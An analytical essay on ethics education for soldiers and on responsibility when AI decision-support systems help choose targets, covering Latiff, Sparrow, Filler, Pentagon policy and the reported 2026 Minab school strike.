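Rules are the easiest part of ethics to teach because they are the same for everyone, instructors can test students on them, and they suit an organization that runs on orders. In *Military Virtue in Practice*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, Gray accepts that armies need rules but argues that rigid ones can paralyze a soldier in combat or let him excuse his actions as "just following orders".

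Gray's alternative is virtue ethics, a tradition that began with Aristotle and aims at good character rather than correct procedure. Soldiers become brave, restrained and wise in judgment by practicing these qualities until they are habits. Gray would replace repetitive ethics modules and slides with one early course, followed by years of coaching from junior leaders. Exercises would include dilemmas throughout, not only at the end, where he finds they feel forced. Leaders would assess soldiers' conduct rather than their attendance. He also wants trained instructors to replace chaplains as ethics teachers and to use a secular curriculum. This is in slight tension with Latiff, whose main source is a chaplain, although just war theory does not require religious belief.

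Some evidence suggests that soldiers learn values in roughly this way. For his doctoral thesis, *Ethics in the British Army*, Grove-White (2019) observed a British infantry company and conducted 22 interviews. He concludes that the army's official values, which include courage, loyalty and respect for others, work partly through a soldier's standing among his comrades. He treats ethical conduct in combat as a practiced skill as much as an act of reflection. One company can't represent a whole army, and interviews are self-reports. Still, the finding may help explain why so many Americans in Iraq would not commit themselves to reporting a comrade, since doing so could badly damage a soldier's standing if it depends on loyalty.

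Other philosophers doubt that character is stable enough to rely on. John Doris, for example, has drawn on experiments such as Milgram's to argue that circumstances often shape conduct more than character does. If he is right, an army should worry at least as much about the situations it puts soldiers in as about their character.

Soldiers can prepare for particular situations, including work with AI, by practicing on cases. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, also in the Australian Army Journal, recommends exercises in which software gives plausible but flawed advice. Leaders would also work out their own plans to compare with the machine's and run drills with the AI switched off. This is meant to make questioning and overriding the software a trained behavior, "not an act of courage". Similarly, Australian gunners already check a computer's firing data by hand against maps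 before they fire. The article also warns that simulations that reward victory and ignore harm to civilians could dull trainees' moral sense.

*Battlefield ethics training*, an article on putting ethical scenarios into field exercises, relays a proposal for morally ambiguous decision games and case studies. Exercises with AI should be ambiguous too. If the software is always wrong, trainees will learn to reject its advice automatically, which is no better than accepting it automatically. In some exercises the machine should be right and the commander wrong, as Ramos was in Khowst. Garlock adds that classroom dilemmas leave out the fatigue, grief and rage of combat, so he too wants ethics included in realistic training. All these drills assume that soldiers will have time to use what they have learned.

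Latiff's approach is closest to practice on cases, because his students apply general principles to particular weapons. They work in a classroom, rested and with time to prepare. This suits future officers who will choose, buy or test weapons, as Latiff did for most of his career, because such decisions can take months. A lieutenant in an ambush has a greater need for the habits Gray describes. Latiff's concern for the feelings that restrain soldiers puts him partly in line with Gray, but a university course can do little to form habits for combat.

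### Leaders, the public and the draft

Even a well-educated soldier can receive orders to fight a foolish war. Latiff therefore wants to educate the people who send soldiers to war and the citizens who allow it. He complains of "technologically illiterate leaders" and of a public that loves super-weapons but gives little attention to where the troops are. He argues that people ignore military matters until something frightens them, and then demand that their leaders act. His example is Iraq in 2003, when politicians stirred up enthusiasm for a war that only the volunteer military would have to fight.

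Latiff supports his case for education with studies from 1948 to 1958, collected by the sociologist Seymour Lipset, that linked limited schooling to intolerance and extreme nationalism. He also cites General George Marshall, who used his Nobel Peace Prize speech to urge schools to teach the causes of past wars with less national prejudice. The studies are old and concern attitudes rather than decisions to fight. Germany had one of the best-educated populations in the world in 1914, and highly educated officials planned the invasion of Iraq. Marshall's point about what schools teach seems stronger than the case for more schooling.

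Latiff's most drastic proposal is compulsory service for everyone, "no exceptions", which he believes would force people to think about war and peace. He admits that the United States is very unlikely to bring back conscription unless someone attacks it directly, but he wants a public discussion.

The philosopher Ryan Jenkins suggested an alternative in his comments on *Future Peace*. As Latiff reports it, the country would vote on a draft, which would take effect if half the public plus one agreed, but only those who voted for it could be drafted. Jenkins asked whether this would be workable and fair. Latiff replied that it seemed fair enough to those who voted yes, but no fairer than drafting everyone and not obviously more workable. In any case, his point was to give the whole public a stake in the decision, not to make the draft fair.

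Jenkins's scheme has an advantage that Latiff doesn't mention: it puts the burden of service on the people who vote for it, while universal service also falls on those who opposed the war. It also has an obvious weakness, because someone who wants a war but doesn't want to serve could vote no and hope that enough others vote yes. If many people did this, the draft would rarely pass, and the country would return to a volunteer force and an unconcerned public.

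It is uncertain whether a draft makes a country more careful about war. In *Drafting Support for War*, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky (2011) ran survey experiments and found that Americans were less willing to support a war if it involved conscription, mainly out of self-interest. Latiff hopes for this effect. But in *No Professional Soldiers, No Militarized Interstate Disputes?*, Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James (2003) found that countries with conscript armies were involved in more military disputes. Some of that may be because threatened countries have more reason to draft people. The United States also had a draft throughout its major combat years in Vietnam, and Latiff concedes that the costs of that war took a long time to turn Americans against it.

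Compulsory service is also hard to reconcile with Latiff's view of soldiers as moral agents. A citizen who studied a war carefully, concluded it was unjust and refused to fight in it would be using the moral judgment Latiff wants to teach, but "no exceptions" seems to rule out that refusal.

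## Who is responsible when machines share the decision

It is clear who made the decision when a soldier refuses an order, but much harder to say who decided on an attack when software found the target, ranked it and left a soldier a few seconds to agree. In 2013 Latiff treated this as a moral line that armies must not cross. Since then he has written about it more as a matter for regulators and contracting officers.

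### The 2013 op-ed

In their Wall Street Journal op-ed, Latiff and McCloskey argued that killing someone is a moral decision, which a machine that follows rules cannot make. In their view, an army that leaves this decision to machines treats the people they kill as things, whereas the Geneva Conventions assume that even an enemy is a person with some worth. They called "death by algorithm" "the ultimate indignity". Noel Sharkey (2013) quoted this line with approval in *Death by algorithm is the ultimate indignity says 2 star general*.

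They predicted that machines would end up deciding anyway. Many robots cost a tenth as much as keeping a soldier in the field. In a chaotic war, operators may lose contact with their drones, and a drone that cannot act alone is then easy to destroy. Officers would still approve attacks, but they would be unable to keep up with the computers and would have "no more than a veneer of human control". A 2012 Pentagon directive promised "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the two men considered wishful thinking.

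A commenter on *The Three Laws*, a Glittering Eye blog post about the op-ed, objected that war is more than systems engineering and that ground robots could barely follow a set route without crashing. The objection was fair in 2013, but the op-ed was about the next two or three decades. In Ukraine, both sides have since fitted some drones with software that steers them through the last stretch of an attack if jamming cuts off the pilot.

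The moral argument is weaker, especially in McCloskey's later solo essay. He published it in December 2020 but probably wrote most of it in 2016, since he calls Ashton Carter the defense secretary. He argues that humanitarian law has no basis left once machines hunt people, and that a society which accepts this will also care less about workers who lose their jobs to automation. Latiff did not sign these claims, and the first is hard to believe. Land mines kill whoever steps on them, without any judgment, and the law of armed conflict has survived their use. McCloskey could reply that mines are an indignity too, and most states have renounced antipersonnel mines. But then the wrong is killing people whom nobody has considered individually, which a bomber crew over a city can do without AI.

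### Regulation instead of a ban

Latiff sounds milder in his reply to critics in Existenz. Asked about a worldwide ban on AI in weapons, he said it would be "neither feasible nor advisable". He thinks such weapons have a role in the right circumstances and "under proper command and control". He wants strict requirements in regulations, contracts and operations, from research through testing to deployment.

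The two positions are mostly compatible. The op-ed opposes machines that decide to kill, while the later essay accepts AI in weapons, which includes software that only steers a missile or sorts radar tracks. Latiff expressed both views in *Nobody's Ready for the Killer Robot*, an interview with Tobin Harshaw from around the end of 2017. He was "very much against lethal autonomy", but he thought campaigners for a ban meant well but had the wrong approach. He expected the work to continue in secret under a ban, so he preferred arms control agreements with limits, inspections and measures against proliferation.

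An agreement that allows each side a limited number of machines that decide to kill would still permit what the op-ed called crossing a moral Rubicon. The op-ed also urged readers not to accept technology as inevitable, but by 2017 Latiff was saying that the major powers were "going to do this regardless". He does not say whether "proper command" means that a person approves each attack or only that an officer switches the weapon on.

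Arms control is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs approval to fire and one that does not may differ only in their software. When Harshaw asked about verification, Latiff suggested visits to laboratories but admitted he had no "pithy answers".

The philosopher Gregory Reichberg (2022) also finds bans "increasingly quixotic" in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*. His main criticism is that Latiff treats all military AI alike. The Aegis system, which defends warships against missiles, relies mainly on expert systems, an older kind of AI built from expert knowledge, and has had years of rigorous testing and improved training. Reichberg thinks most of Latiff's worries apply only to neural networks, which learn from examples and whose results even their designers may be unable to trace. Latiff called this "a valid comment" and agreed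 that expert systems and systems for orderly fields such as logistics are less worrying.

He may have conceded too much. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members under stress reported it descending toward them. So even a well-understood system can be part of a disaster if people have only minutes to decide. Reichberg himself credits Latiff with showing that software which only recommends targets can lead to catastrophe under time pressure, and he wants arms control talks to cover such software as well as autonomous weapons.

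### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known account of the problem in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the designers had warned that the machine might make its own choices, it seems unfair to blame them for this one. It also seems unfair to blame the commander, who could neither predict nor control the attack, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to answer for its deaths, so he considers any use of such weapons wrong.

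Lukas Filler replies in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that any such gap comes from an institution's choices, not the technology. An autonomous weapon, like a rifle, has no intentions. The person who authorizes its use supplies the intention, and must not use a weapon whose effects they cannot reasonably foresee. Filler compares that person to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The Navy still relieves her of command because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

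The comparison answers only part of Sparrow's argument. An institution can always decide in advance who must answer for a weapon, but Sparrow was asking who deserves blame, and the Navy can relieve a captain without thinking her morally at fault. The captain could also watch her officers at work, while a commander may receive software he cannot examine. Filler answers that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to use it for killing. If that is right, the commander is to blame for switching it on, even if it then behaved unpredictably. The remaining case would be a well-tested machine that does something nobody had reason to expect, which may be better described as an accident.

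A gap in responsibility could even be useful. Reichberg quotes Nathan Leys, who has studied autonomous weapons in international crises: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." A state whose drone strayed across a border and killed someone could blame a malfunction, and its neighbor could accept the excuse to avoid a war. But a state that meant to attack could use the same excuse.

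### One mistaken strike

Sparrow wrote about machines that act alone. With a decision support system, a person always approves the attack and is the obvious one to blame, though the blame may belong to someone else.

Suppose such a system recommends a missile strike on a building it rates 91 percent likely to be a militia headquarters. A lieutenant has forty seconds to decide, and she approves the strike. But the militia moved out a year ago, and the missile kills fourteen people in what is now a clinic.

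The lieutenant saw the score, a map and a photograph. She did not see that the main intelligence report was fourteen months old, because the date was on another screen. She was formally in the loop and could have rejected the recommendation or asked for more time. But she could not have checked the building in forty seconds, and if officers who kept asking for time tended to lose their posts, she had less freedom than she had on paper.

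Her commander had set the forty-second limit. He didn't know about the clinic, but he knew from an intelligence officer's complaint that the files on that town were old. He could have ordered a fresh look at every building before an attack. He deserves more blame than the lieutenant, since he ran the system at a speed that made her approval a formality.

The company's engineers knew that the score did not fall as the information aged. They could have fixed this or shown the information's date beside the score, though they had no say in how much time an operator would get. If they warned the army plainly, much of their blame passes to the officers who ignored the warning. If they hid the fault to win the contract, they may be more to blame than anyone else.

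The defense ministry bought the software without asking for a test on old data, and it had cut the staff who updated the lists of schools and hospitals. No minister had heard of the clinic or the lieutenant. But only the ministry could set rules for every unit, and the state owes the families an explanation and compensation no matter which individuals were at fault.

Many people are therefore responsible, but each may see their own share as small. Filler describes how such decisions break up into gathering data, classifying, scoring and recommending, so that everyone involved can feel like a technician. He warns of people who become "liability-bearing bottlenecks" with no practical ability to intervene, while senior leaders plead that they knew too little. An investigator would find the lieutenant's name in the log within minutes, but could take months to find out who cut the staff.

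### Teaching soldiers who have seconds to decide

This is a serious difficulty for Latiff's case for education. Suppose the lieutenant had taken his course at Notre Dame and done well. She would understand distinction and proportionality and know that software makes mistakes, but she still would not know that the building was a clinic. Her education might make things worse, because a prosecutor could argue that she of all people should have known better, and she might tell herself the same for years. The training that seemed to improve conduct in Iraq dealt mostly with acts such as hitting a civilian, where a soldier knows whom he is hitting.

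Filler would have people make most of the moral decisions in advance, as those in charge of Iron Dome already do. He also wants designers to build in friction. In the lieutenant's case, the software could be set not to recommend any building whose file was more than ninety days old. Commanders would need to know what data a system was trained on and where it was likely to fail. On this view, the commander and the officials who buy the software need education even more than the lieutenant does. That suits Latiff's course quite well, since some of his students may one day write the requirements for such systems.

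The lieutenant still needs some of it. She can't check the building, but she has hours, rather than seconds, to recognize that she is approving attacks she can't check, and she can tell her commander at the end of the shift.

Ethics education will do little good if the army punishes a soldier for speaking up, and the incentives already favor approving targets. If she rejects a target that really is an enemy headquarters, she alone is responsible for the mistake, but if she approves an attack on a clinic, she can point to the machine's score. McCloskey describes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor who overrules treatment software may face a lawsuit if the patient dies.

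Filler also denies that commanders can avoid guilt by refusing to use AI. If a carefully limited system would hit fewer civilians than the familiar human method, a commander who refuses it accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of his own conscience. The argument is good when the evidence for the system is strong, but commanders will often have to choose before they have it.

### What American policy requires

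Latiff complained in Existenz that the Pentagon publishes principles for AI but does not set firm requirements. He noted that contractors do most of its research and that, for them, "if it is not in the contract, words are meaningless".

Latiff was partly wrong about autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is binding within the department. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Reichberg cited this review and suggested that the Pentagon understood the risks better than Latiff gave it credit for.

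The directive requires less than many people suppose, however. The 2012 policy did not require a human to always be in the loop, though Latiff told Harshaw that it did. It required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander may be able to satisfy that by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, so the lieutenant's system could have reached her without that review.

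Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, put speed first in the AI strategy he issued in January 2026. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, and he judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid legal uses. Latiff had asked for contract terms that would bind the companies building these systems to safety requirements. Hegseth's terms also bind the companies, but they remove limits on use. Latiff's complaint is therefore stronger in 2026 than when he made it, and stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons.

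Latiff thought European rules, by contrast, were "specific and enforceable". If he meant the European Union's AI Act, that law is a poor model for armies because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

### The Minab school strike

Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People arguing over AI targeting could already point to a missile attack that had destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on February 28, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran.

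The local prosecutor counted 156 dead in the attack, while United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States was firing in that war. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The military had still not officially accepted responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

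The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from December 2025 that shows the school walled off from the compound, with people in front of the building. Anyone who had carefully studied a recent image could have seen that the two were separate.

In September the UN investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a formal finding that requires less proof than a criminal conviction. According to Kyle Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article on an antiwar news site, they also rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the compound had hit the school by accident. So someone aimed at the building, though not necessarily knowing that it was a school. The investigators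 accused US forces of recklessness (Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026), which fits a failure to check better than an intention to kill children.

Nobody has established what part AI played in the strike. According to Middle East Eye, the New York Times reported that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

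Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a decision support system the Pentagon uses for targeting, recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if all this is true, Maven may not have changed the outcome, because an officer working by hand from the same outdated data could have chosen the same building.

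If the reports are accurate, Minab is much like the clinic case, and Sparrow's gap is not the main problem. People failed to update the data, cut the staff who might have caught the error and approved the target. The families have no public account of who those people were. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the nearly finished report would not be released until after the November 3 elections (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, from accountability, which means that a person answers for it. The Pentagon may already have traceability, since its investigators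 have interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. A second system might well catch an outdated file, provided it has newer information than the first.
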